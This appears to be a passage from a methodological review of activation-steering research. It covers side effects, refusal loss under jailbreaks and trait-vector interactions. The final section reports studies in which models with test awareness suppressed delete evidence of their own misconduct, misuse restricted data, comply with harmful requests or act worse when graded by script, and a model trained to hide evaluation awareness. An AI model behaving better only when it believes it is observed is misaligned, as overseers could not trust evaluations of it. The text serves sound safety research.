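Suppose that steering A changes B. The vector may contain a direction for B as well as one for A, which would make it a fat-handed intervention in Eronen's sense. Or A may itself affect B, as fear makes people cautious. Or steering may have disturbed the model generally, and B would have changed whatever direction the researcher chose. These explanations predict different results in three tests:

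| Source of the change in B | Random directions matched for KL divergence | Same vector reversed | A changed by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Little change in B | B changes the other way | B need not change |
| A affects B | Little change in B | B changes the other way | B changes again |
| General disturbance | B changes | B changes the same way | B need not change |

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Weak steering sometimes improved scores that it was not meant to affect. Reversing the steering direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so a general effect of weak disturbances could not explain the gains.

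Only the last test distinguishes a shared direction from a causal link. A researcher could raise thoroughness with a prompt, or with a vector made from different examples, until the thoroughness score matched the steered model's. If thoroughness itself makes the model disclose uncertainty, disclosure should rise with either method. Prompts can be fat-handed too, so several methods with little in common are better than one. Ong and colleagues' main matrices can't distinguish the two explanations because they use only one vector for each behaviour.

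Researchers can also remove the part of the vector that affects B. If A still rises as much but B no longer changes, the rise in A did not cause the earlier change in B.

### Effects on refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models with vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy. They derived none of these vectors from refusals. Some vectors made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests and others made them less likely to, and the changes were larger when the request included a simple jailbreak. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on jailbreaks. But removing the part of the vector along that direction typically reduced the effect by only 15 to 25 per cent.

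Ong and colleagues found no such relation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and changes in refusal. They scored refusals of borderline requests, whereas Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks. This difference may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested it. For now, a low cosine is poor evidence that a vector will leave refusals unchanged.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by searching for the direction to remove. They adjusted it to restore refusals, on the condition that the steered behaviour stayed close to the original and refusals of harmless requests did not increase. In three models, the edited vectors brought average compliance with harmful requests to near or below its unsteered level. The vectors kept an average of 88 to 113 per cent of the intended effect, depending on the model,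 and about 75 per cent in the weakest case. Steering could therefore produce the traits without most of the loss of refusals.

It is less clear that Li and Kasneci found the part of each vector that caused the loss. Removing a freely chosen direction from a vector can add a new component that counteracts the harm. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the vector (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has a component along the second axis that the original lacked. Such a component may explain the cases where refusals became stronger than in the unsteered model.

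### The least disruptive change

Li and Kasneci knew which side effect they wanted to remove. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, a method meant to limit side effects without the researcher having to list them. The researcher sets how closely the steered activation should align with the target direction, and COAST searches for the least disruptive activation that meets this requirement.

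Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to a length of one. The requirement is d·x = α, where α is now a cosine and not a steering strength. Many activations satisfy it, just as many places share a latitude. Among them, COAST looks for the one that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. It penalises changes more heavily along directions in which activations are usually large, on the assumption that disturbing these does more harm. If one direction has a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, a change of 1 along the first has a penalty of 9, while a change of 2 along the second has a penalty of 4. COAST may therefore choose a longer move with a smaller penalty. If every direction had the same weight, the best choice would be to rotate h straight towards d.

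In a Qwen model, this measure of side effects correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the comparison covered a range of steering strengths, and stronger steering would increase almost any measure of disruption while lowering accuracy. Comparing COAST with simple rotation is more informative, and COAST's gains over rotation were small. It induced the target behaviour more often in three of four models, by at most 2.1 percentage points, and average accuracy differed by no more than 0.4 points in any model.

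### What specificity should mean

COAST counts any change outside the target direction as damage. An engineer may want that, but a psychologist would doubt that a manipulation had produced fear if it changed nothing else. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* describes a check that a video meant to cause anxiety changes only anxiety. The video would fail this check even if the only other changes were ordinary consequences of anxiety, such as distraction. Woodward's conditions are more lenient because they allow the construct's own effects and exclude only routes that bypass the construct.

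A steering vector is specific in this sense if its side effects come about through the construct. Researchers can test this by predicting beforehand which other behaviours the construct should raise, lower or leave alone. Steering towards thoroughness should produce more examples and fewer one-line answers, but there is no obvious reason for it to change how a model treats an angry customer. If the expected side effects appear, they are evidence that the vector works through thoroughness, especially if they recur when researchers change thoroughness in other ways. A prediction of no change also needs to specify how small a change counts as none. Ong and colleagues treat non-significant entries as zero, although their study could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.1 points.

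The predictions should also cover situations in which two explanations of the vector predict different behaviour. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered well without any text, but irrelevant text misled them more easily. The vector may therefore have made them rely more on any text they were given, relevant or not. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar check on tasks that the model already does well. If steering makes performance on these tasks collapse, researchers should describe it as biasing the model towards certain answers, not as repairing its reasoning.

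A vector can also appear specific because it barely changes the target behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and that any steering method with a larger intended effect than their main prompting method also had larger side effects overall. Comparisons of specificity are therefore fair only between interventions that change the target behaviour by the same amount.

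## Steering two traits at once

Psychologists who suspect that two causes affect the same behaviour often manipulate both in one experiment. In the simplest version, a two-by-two factorial design, they assign participants to four groups, which receive neither manipulation, only the first, only the second, or both. This shows whether the effect of one manipulation depends on the other. Researchers can do the same with a language model by adding two steering vectors, separately and together. If the vectors act on separate constructs, we might expect each to have the same effect in combination as alone.

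### Factorial experiments and interactions

Suppose a psychologist makes some participants angry and puts some under time pressure, then counts how many of 20 risky bets they accept. The group averages are:

| | Not angry | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 6 | 9 |
| Time pressure | 8 | 14 |

Anger alone adds 3 bets and time pressure alone adds 2, but together they add 8. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects, here 8 − 5 = 3. If Y₀ is the score with neither manipulation, Y_A and Y_B are the scores with one, and Y_AB is the score with both, then

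I = (Y_AB − Y₀) − [(Y_A − Y₀) + (Y_B − Y₀)] = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y₀

If the interaction I is zero, the effects are additive. Each measured behaviour has its own interaction, so a study of two traits needs scores for both traits in all four conditions.

The limits of a scale can produce a false interaction. Suppose a judge model rates warmth from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scores 60, a vector for extraversion raises this to 90, and a vector for agreeableness raises it to 85. If the effects were additive, the two vectors together would give 115, but the scale stops at 100. The calculated interaction is then 100 − 90 − 85 + 60 = −15, even if neither vector interferes with the other.

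Researchers can avoid this by steering more weakly. When the outcome is a probability, they can also measure log-odds. If two vectors each multiply the odds of an answer by 9, either one alone raises its probability from 50 to 90 per cent, and both together raise it to about 99. The joint effect is then about 49 percentage points, well below the 80 expected from adding the two separate effects, even though the effects add exactly in log-odds.

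### Every pair of 19 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered the model Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 traits, including evil, sarcasm and the Big Five, for a total of 171 pairs. They added both mean-difference vectors at layer 20, each at a strength of 2.5, the highest they had tried with single vectors. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this with the trait's highest score when they steered it alone. They sorted the pairs into three classes:

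- In 64 constructive pairs, both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell by more than 20 points.
- In 67 dominant pairs, one trait scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20 points.
- In 40 destructive pairs, both traits fell by more than 20 points.

These definitions overlap, since a pair in which both scores fell from 90 to 60 would count as both dominant and destructive.

Zeng and colleagues had already tested each trait alone. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called a trait steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. Of the 19 traits, three were natural and 16 were steerable.

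| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Every destructive pair combined two steerable traits. This is plausible because a natural trait's score depends little on its vector. If steering raises a natural trait from 85 to 90, losing the vector's whole effect lowers the score by only 5 points, whereas a steerable trait raised from 20 to 80 can lose 60. Interference between the vectors can therefore make two steerable traits collapse, but it usually doesn't do this to a natural one. The second vector could still have pushed a natural trait well below its unsteered level, but in these pairs it never did so while the other trait also collapsed. If destructive outcomes had been spread evenly across pairs, about 12 would have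 involved a natural trait. But all 51 pairs with a natural trait use the same three natural traits, so the pattern depends on three traits in one model.

The classes are not interactions in the factorial sense, because the audit does not report how each vector alone affected the other trait. Suppose the unsteered model scores 40 for trait B. B's vector alone raises this to 90, and A's vector alone lowers it to 10. If the effects are additive, both vectors together give 60. This is 30 points lower than with B's vector alone, so the pair could count as dominant even though the interaction is zero. The loss would come from a side effect of A's vector on B, of the kind that Ong and colleagues found to be common.

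Adding two vectors at full strength also changes the model's activations more than adding one. If the vectors are equally long, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either when they are perpendicular, and 1.57 times as long when their cosine is 0.24. Destructive pairs had the most similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Destructive pairs are therefore unlikely to have failed mainly because their vectors cancelled out. Coherence collapse may have lowered both scores instead. Replacing each vector in a pair, in turn, with a random vector of the same length would help test this, but Zeng and colleagues ran no random-vector controls.

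### Why two vectors interfere

Even when the total dose is tolerable, adding the vectors may not give each trait the dose the researcher intended. If researchers multiply every vector by the same number, the trait with the longest vector gets the largest dose. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of trait vectors in a small Llama model. At layer 7, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. At layer 14, the ratio was only 1.4, and a different trait could have the longest vector.

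The directions may also overlap. At layer 14, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46. If two vectors have a length of 1 and a cosine of −0.45, their sum has a component of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each, so each trait gets just over half its intended dose. At a cosine of 0.46, each gets 1.46 times its intended dose. A difference in length can make the effect of overlap worse. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long as the concise one, the component along the concise direction would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so adding both vectors would push the model slightly away from conciseness.

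A third problem arises when researchers add the vectors at different layers. They usually compute the second vector from an unsteered model, but by the time the model reaches that layer, the first vector has already changed the activations. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained each new vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths. They then steered Llama 3 8B towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, with a judge model scoring its short self-descriptions from 1 to 5:

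| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained on shifted activations | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors damaged the text more and barely changed the traits. This fits the explanation, but the new vectors also overlapped less with one another, which could account for some of the improvement. The choice of layer also mattered. When Hoppe and colleagues chose layers at random, extraversion fell slightly, to 3.30, and neuroticism hardly changed, at 2.92.

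### Summing, orthogonalising and separating

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several remedies. They made vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions, archaic language and emojis, and first found the best layer and strength for each vector separately. They then combined pairs in four ways:

- Orthogonalising removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first, then adds both at their tuned strengths.
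- The separate-layers method adds each vector at its own best layer, or at neighbouring layers if both work best at the same one.
- The tuned mean averages the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength, which halves both doses.
- The unit mean scales both vectors to a length of one, averages them and multiplies the result by a shared strength.

The table shows how far the average trait score fell compared with steering each trait alone, and how coherent the text was, both on 100-point scales.

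| Method | Fall in Qwen | Coherence in Qwen | Fall in Llama | Coherence in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit mean, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and steering at separate layers had no clear advantage. The tuned mean halved the doses, yet it did almost as well as orthogonalising on trait scores and produced more coherent text, which suggests that two full doses were too much for the model. The methods differ in dose as well as geometry, so the table can't show which geometry is best. The methods in the first three rows also overlap, because orthogonalising and the tuned mean both become the separate-layers method when the two vectors have different best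 layers.

Orthogonalising two steering vectors can preserve the push towards one trait while weakening the push towards the other. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of −0.6. Their plain sum is (0.4, 0.8), which has a component of 0.4 along each vector. Removing the shared part from the second vector leaves (0, 0.8), so the new sum is (1, 0.8). Its component along the first vector is 1, the same as when that vector is added alone, but its component along the original second vector is only −0.6 + 0.64 = 0.04.

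Ghasemi and colleagues tested the plain sum of the trait vectors at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. In a Qwen model, steering one trait at a time, such as deception or empathy, raised that trait's score by an average of 1.60 on a ten-point scale. With two traits at once, the average gain was 0.03. In the small Llama model, the corresponding gains were 1.26 and 0.74. Their own method, ORBIT, rotates activations within the space spanned by all the trait directions, and only at tokens whose activations point away from a desired trait. With two traits, its average gain in Qwen was 1.78. But ORBIT acts throughout the model and the plain sum at only one layer, so ORBIT's better results may not come from rotation alone.

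Steering a model toward two traits at once can raise their average score while lowering the score for one of them. For pairs of conversational tones in the small Llama model, simply adding the two steering vectors raised the average score from 5.06 to 5.72, but the score for the tone that benefited less fell by 0.08. Researchers therefore need to report each trait separately.

Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors. As they added vectors, trait expression kept falling, and most methods ended with little or none, but text steered with the unit mean became more coherent. This may be because averaging weakens the steering. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length one has a length of 1/√n and gives each trait 1/n of the shared strength. With four traits, each gets a quarter of the strength, and the total push is half as large as with one.

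### Evidence that traits combine independently

*PERSONA* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that personality traits correspond to nearly perpendicular vectors that researchers can add and subtract. One of its experiments is a full two-by-two design, with vectors for inventiveness and nervousness at a strength of 1. The last row applies the interaction formula to its scores:

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
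|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The effects are almost perfectly additive, even for carelessness, which neither vector was meant to change.

Another experiment held an outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied a compassion vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. *PERSONA* treats this as evidence of causal independence. The compassion vector did hardly affect extraversion, but because the outgoing vector was always present, the experiment can't show whether it changed the compassion vector's effect.

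The paper's single-vector results suggest that the outgoing vector weakened the effect of subtracting the compassion vector. Subtracting compassion lowered agreeableness by 19.0 points without the outgoing vector (from 90.8 to 71.8), but by only 5.7 points with it (from 91.0 to 85.3). The interaction is therefore 13.3 points. These scores come from separate experiments, so the comparison needs repeating in one design, but the difference is much larger than the reported margins of error of less than two points. A ceiling can create or hide an interaction, and adding compassion could hardly have revealed one here because agreeableness was already above 90.

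Some of *PERSONA*'s vectors are also far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.60 between nervous and careless. Even so, the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by only 15.4. If the two vectors are about equally long, this moved the activation along the careless direction by 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 times the careless vector's length. The careless vector at a strength of 1 raised carelessness by 81.0 points. Two vectors can therefore overlap considerably without producing similar behaviour.

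Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, also link successful combinations to nearly perpendicular vectors. In four Llama and Qwen models, they combined a vector for changing the output language with one for making answers shorter. Language steering worked best at earlier layers and conciseness steering at middle ones. When they added each vector at its own best layer, they could steer both traits at once. At later layers, the vectors became more similar and the combination less reliable. But language steering alone had almost no effect at the latest layer they tested, so the vectors' similarity may not explain why the combination became less reliable.

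Kang and colleagues measured conciseness by how many fewer tokens the model wrote with steering than without it. The same content can take a different number of tokens in another language, so a factorial analysis would also need the length of answers steered only for language. Answers can score well on these measures and still be poorly written. One of their successful examples answers a question about vaccination in broken German, saying little more than that vaccines prevent infection, illness and pain.

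### One direction with four effects

Many of these studies rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that directions in activation space correspond to the concepts a model uses. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges its claims that adding two directions combines their concepts and that making a direction longer increases the intensity of its concept or the model's confidence in it.

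Hewitt used gradient descent, which improves a vector in small steps, to find a single direction that steered a model towards four tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

Simple functions show how this is possible. If x is the distance along a direction, a feedforward network can compute

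f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The function f is 0 at x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. A behaviour that depended on f would appear only at strengths near 2, and another behaviour could use the same direction at strengths near 4. For two vectors at strengths x and y, the function max(0, x + y − 1) is 0 when one vector has strength 1 and the other is absent, but 1 when both have strength 1. At these strengths, adding both vectors produces a behaviour that neither produces alone, with an interaction of 1.

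Hewitt optimised these vectors for their peculiar effects, so they may not correspond to anything a model normally represents. Hewitt replies to this objection that mean differences are not obviously more natural, that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it precisely. That is a fair demand, and Shih and colleagues' function vectors show that averaging activations does not guarantee a natural intervention. But searching for a vector with four effects can show only that such vectors exist, not how often a mean difference between two sets of prompts behaves this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

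The experiments refute the common inference that a vector that works at one strength will have the same effect, only stronger or weaker, at another. They also complement Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors can have the same effect, by showing that one direction can have several. *PERSONA*'s additive result for inventiveness and nervousness is still good evidence about those two vectors at a strength of 1. To show that they combine linearly in general, researchers would have to vary both strengths.

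### When are two constructs distinct?

Perpendicular vectors are weak evidence that two constructs are distinct, because random directions are nearly perpendicular too. Cho and colleagues' two probes were also nearly perpendicular, even though both were for correctness. Orthogonalising can make any two vectors that don't lie on the same line perpendicular, without changing the model.

Testing for an interaction doesn't establish whether two steering vectors change one construct or two. If the dose-response curve is straight, applying the same extraversion vector twice has twice the effect of applying it once, so the interaction is zero although there is only one construct. Steering two distinct constructs can also produce an interaction, because they may influence the same later step or the two interventions together may be strong enough to make the model incoherent.

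Selective effects are more informative. If one vector changes only the first behaviour and another changes only the second, it is hard to explain both results as an increase or decrease in a single construct. In *PERSONA*, the inventive vector raised inventiveness by 25.1 points and lowered nervousness by 0.2, while the nervous vector raised nervousness by 32.6 points and lowered inventiveness by 0.2. But Hewitt's single direction also had selective effects, each at a different strength, so researchers need to show that the selectivity holds over a range of strengths.

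As with single traits, the vectors might still change only the model's vocabulary, so researchers should also test whether each vector selectively affects behaviour that the trait words don't describe. For example, the inventive vector might make a model try a wider range of solutions to a puzzle, while the nervous vector might make it check its answer more often.

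## Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. Language models may do something similar. When a developer gives a model an invented scenario that tempts it to delete evidence, the model may remark that the situation looks like a test and then keep the evidence. If it behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested, it may behave worse in ordinary use.

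A psychologist can hide the observers or mislead participants about a study's purpose, but can't directly remove a participant's suspicion. With a language model, researchers can try to do this by suppressing a direction that seems to represent the belief that a test is under way. They keep the scenario the same and see whether the model misbehaves more often. They call the belief evaluation awareness, a term that refers to what the model computes and writes and doesn't imply conscious experience.

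### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the developer Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives a detailed example. One set of tests used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting records of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80 per cent of its responses and never took the unethical action. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took it about 11 per cent of the time.

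The researchers then suppressed each of 14 vectors separately by steering in the opposite direction at every token. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a few active parts, each with its own direction. Researchers label these parts afterwards, and the labels here included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the model as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as simply having a conversation.

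Suppressing any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Behaviour changed less consistently. Suppressing the most effective vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions, such as destroying evidence, from zero to 8 or 9 per cent. With most of the others, the rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 per cent.

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the other features. Suppressing them reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the intervention alone probably did not cause the misbehaviour. The control is weaker for the four prompt-pair vectors, because their lengths varied and the random features did not match them. Vectors of equal length also don't necessarily disturb the model equally, as the sycophancy experiments showed.

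The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, suppression raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. The number stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime, but the unsteered model had mentioned a test in only 10 per cent of those, so there may have been less awareness to remove. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and with some vectors suppressed it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model behaves well partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because of improvements that don't depend on it.

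Two transcripts suggest different explanations for misbehavior under steering. In one scenario, the model could delete files that would reveal its misconduct. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. With the testing vector suppressed, it deleted the files, which suggests that an unspoken belief about being tested had contributed to the refusal. But it deleted them without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for misaligned responses in the unsteered model. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may instead have degraded its reasoning. In the other transcript, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the data policy, so it had noticed the rule.

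Anthropic also checked whether the features predict misalignment in 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so these features explain little of the natural variation in the model's behaviour.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a different kind of control. The researchers computed control vectors in the same way as the awareness vectors, but from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with tests or ethics, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

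Anthropic first ran automated audits, in which another model sets up scenarios and looks for bad behaviour. Of the four awareness vectors, only the one contrasting testing with conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour when suppressed. The increase was moderate, and mainly involved the model cooperating with harmful requests and instructions. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also wonder this in ordinary use, and the audits would not have overstated its good behaviour.

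Suppression had almost no effect on the model's behavior in scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but the model may have behaved well because it still believed it was being tested. Anthropic checked for this belief in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Suppression nearly eliminated mentions of a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of responses.

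Mentions of a test are a poor manipulation check because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

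In April 2026, Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. One of the vectors came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching. These prompts describe conduct as well as observation, so this vector could influence behaviour directly. Suppression reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card appeared the same month, than in earlier models.

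Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes the experiment again, and its summary calls the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness modest. In June, Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones.

### Opposite effects in three reasoning models

Suppressing test awareness doesn't always make a model behave worse. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each model pairs of harmful requests that were identical except for a name or web address, which was plausible in one version and obviously invented in the other. A judge model then marked the passages in which the reasoning model discussed whether the user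 was testing it, and the researchers trained a probe to recognise the activations at those passages.

They steered the models by editing the 800 rows of feedforward weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction. On a standard set of harmful requests, subtracting the direction reduced mentions of an evaluation to zero in all three models.

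Abdelnabi and Salem measured the models' behaviour by asking them to use a software tool for harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, and counting how often they called the tool. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Name in the request | Awareness suppressed | Unedited | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 29 | 36 | 56 |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 53 | 70 | 85 |
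| Qwen3-32B | Real | 42 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 68 | 38 | 42 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9 | 12 | 28 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 15 | 21 | 40 |

Suppressing awareness made QwQ safer and Distill-Qwen slightly safer, but it roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance. One possible reason is that a model that believes it is being tested may refuse because someone is checking whether it will, or comply because nothing in the scenario is real and compliance seems harmless. All three unedited models complied more often when the name was invented, which is consistent with the second kind of reasoning. The edits changed both kinds, so they may have removed a reason to refuse in one model and a reason to comply in another.

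Damage to the model's ability to refuse could also explain Qwen3's results. Its compliance rose in both directions, though only slightly when awareness increased, and the edits for suppressing awareness were up to five times as strong as those for increasing it. The main experiments did not test this explanation with random edits of the same size. Damage could also make a model look safer, because a model that could no longer write a valid tool call would count as having refused.

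### Models that reveal what they take for a test

In all these experiments, researchers had to guess whether the model believed a particular prompt was a test. They can reduce the guesswork with a model organism, a model trained to have a known trait so that they can try their methods on it.

Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained to write type hints during evaluations but not in deployment (ordinary use). Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold or a function should return. The model also treats any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation, so researchers know one situation that it takes for a test and what it will do there. When Hua and colleagues steered the model towards deployment, it wrote fewer type hints.

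The experiment is a positive control for steering. If the type hints had remained, the researchers would have known that their vector had failed to change the behaviour that depends on the belief. Type hints are also morally neutral, so a vector that merely made the model less ethical should not affect them. It is harder to rule out that steering damaged the model's ability to code, because a damaged model might write simpler code. Asking the steered model to add type hints would show whether it can still write them.

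In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues presented a model organism that does more than write code. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print a section sign, §, whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning while still printing the sign. The sign's presence or absence gave them a visible marker for each response.

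They tried to change how often the marker appeared in two ways. The first was to add a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that the interaction was an evaluation, was not an evaluation, or was deployment. The second was to add, at six layers, a mean-difference vector from Hua and colleagues' work. The table shows the percentage of responses containing the marker on four of the 14 datasets they compared.

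| Intervention | Harmful requests | Real user conversations | Reasoning problems | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 14.8 | 63.2 | 99.7 |
| Prompt: evaluation | 94.3 | 62.1 | 83.3 | 99.9 |
| Vector: evaluation | 40.8 | 37.5 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
| Prompt: not an evaluation | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prompt: deployment | 3.3 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 98.3 |
| Vector: deployment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 90.6 |

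On harmful requests, the vector raised the marker rate from 5 to 41 per cent. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain this increase, because there is no particular reason that damage would make the model print a section sign. But the prompt had a much larger effect than the vector. The difference was greatest on exam questions, where a sentence saying that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while the vector left it in 91 per cent of responses.

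However, a prompt saying that the model was in deployment lowered the rate by less than the vector did on all 14 datasets. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be undergoing evaluation, so the prompt need not change whether the model believes it is being tested.

A larger effect on the marker also doesn't prove that prompts are better at changing beliefs. The training documents taught the model a rule connecting evaluation with the section sign. If the model is told in the prompt that there is no evaluation, it may apply the rule to that statement, even if other cues still suggest a test. A steering vector avoids this problem because it contains no statement that the model could take as an instruction, but it may change more than the belief.

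The marker tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked on a test-like question (rank correlation 0.42), but it was almost uncorrelated with remarks about the user's intention to test the model (−0.09). Awareness of that intention is probably more important in safety tests. In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, much like Anthropic's, the marker appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of responses, even when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. Success with this model organism therefore can't show that a vector works in those scenarios.

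Donnelly and colleagues also used the marker to test methods for detecting unspoken awareness. They measured how often each method gave a higher reading to a response with the marker than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The vector in the table, which steered the model best, scored a median of 0.485 across four datasets as a probe. The best activation oracle reading scored a median of 0.632. Anthropic used a similar tool to estimate how much unspoken awareness remained in Opus 4.6, so that estimate is uncertain too, though the oracle and the model were different.

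### Steering towards automated grading

A related experiment changed the model's belief about who would grade its answer. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) used 270 pairs of prompts to steer Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair said that a script would verify the answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill a person in one fictional scenario and to commit corporate espionage in another. Steering towards the human made both less likely, and made the model more willing to give a better answer even if it would get a lower score.

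Some results don't fit a general shift towards misbehaviour. In a text-based game, steering towards the script made the model kill more often but deceive and manipulate less. Steering towards the script also slightly reduced blackmail. In early tests, the model was more sycophantic when the researchers steered it towards the human.

Steering in either direction slightly lowered accuracy on competition mathematics problems, and coding performance did not differ significantly between the two directions. Rates of killing and espionage, however, rose with steering in one direction and fell with steering in the other, which lost capability can't easily explain.

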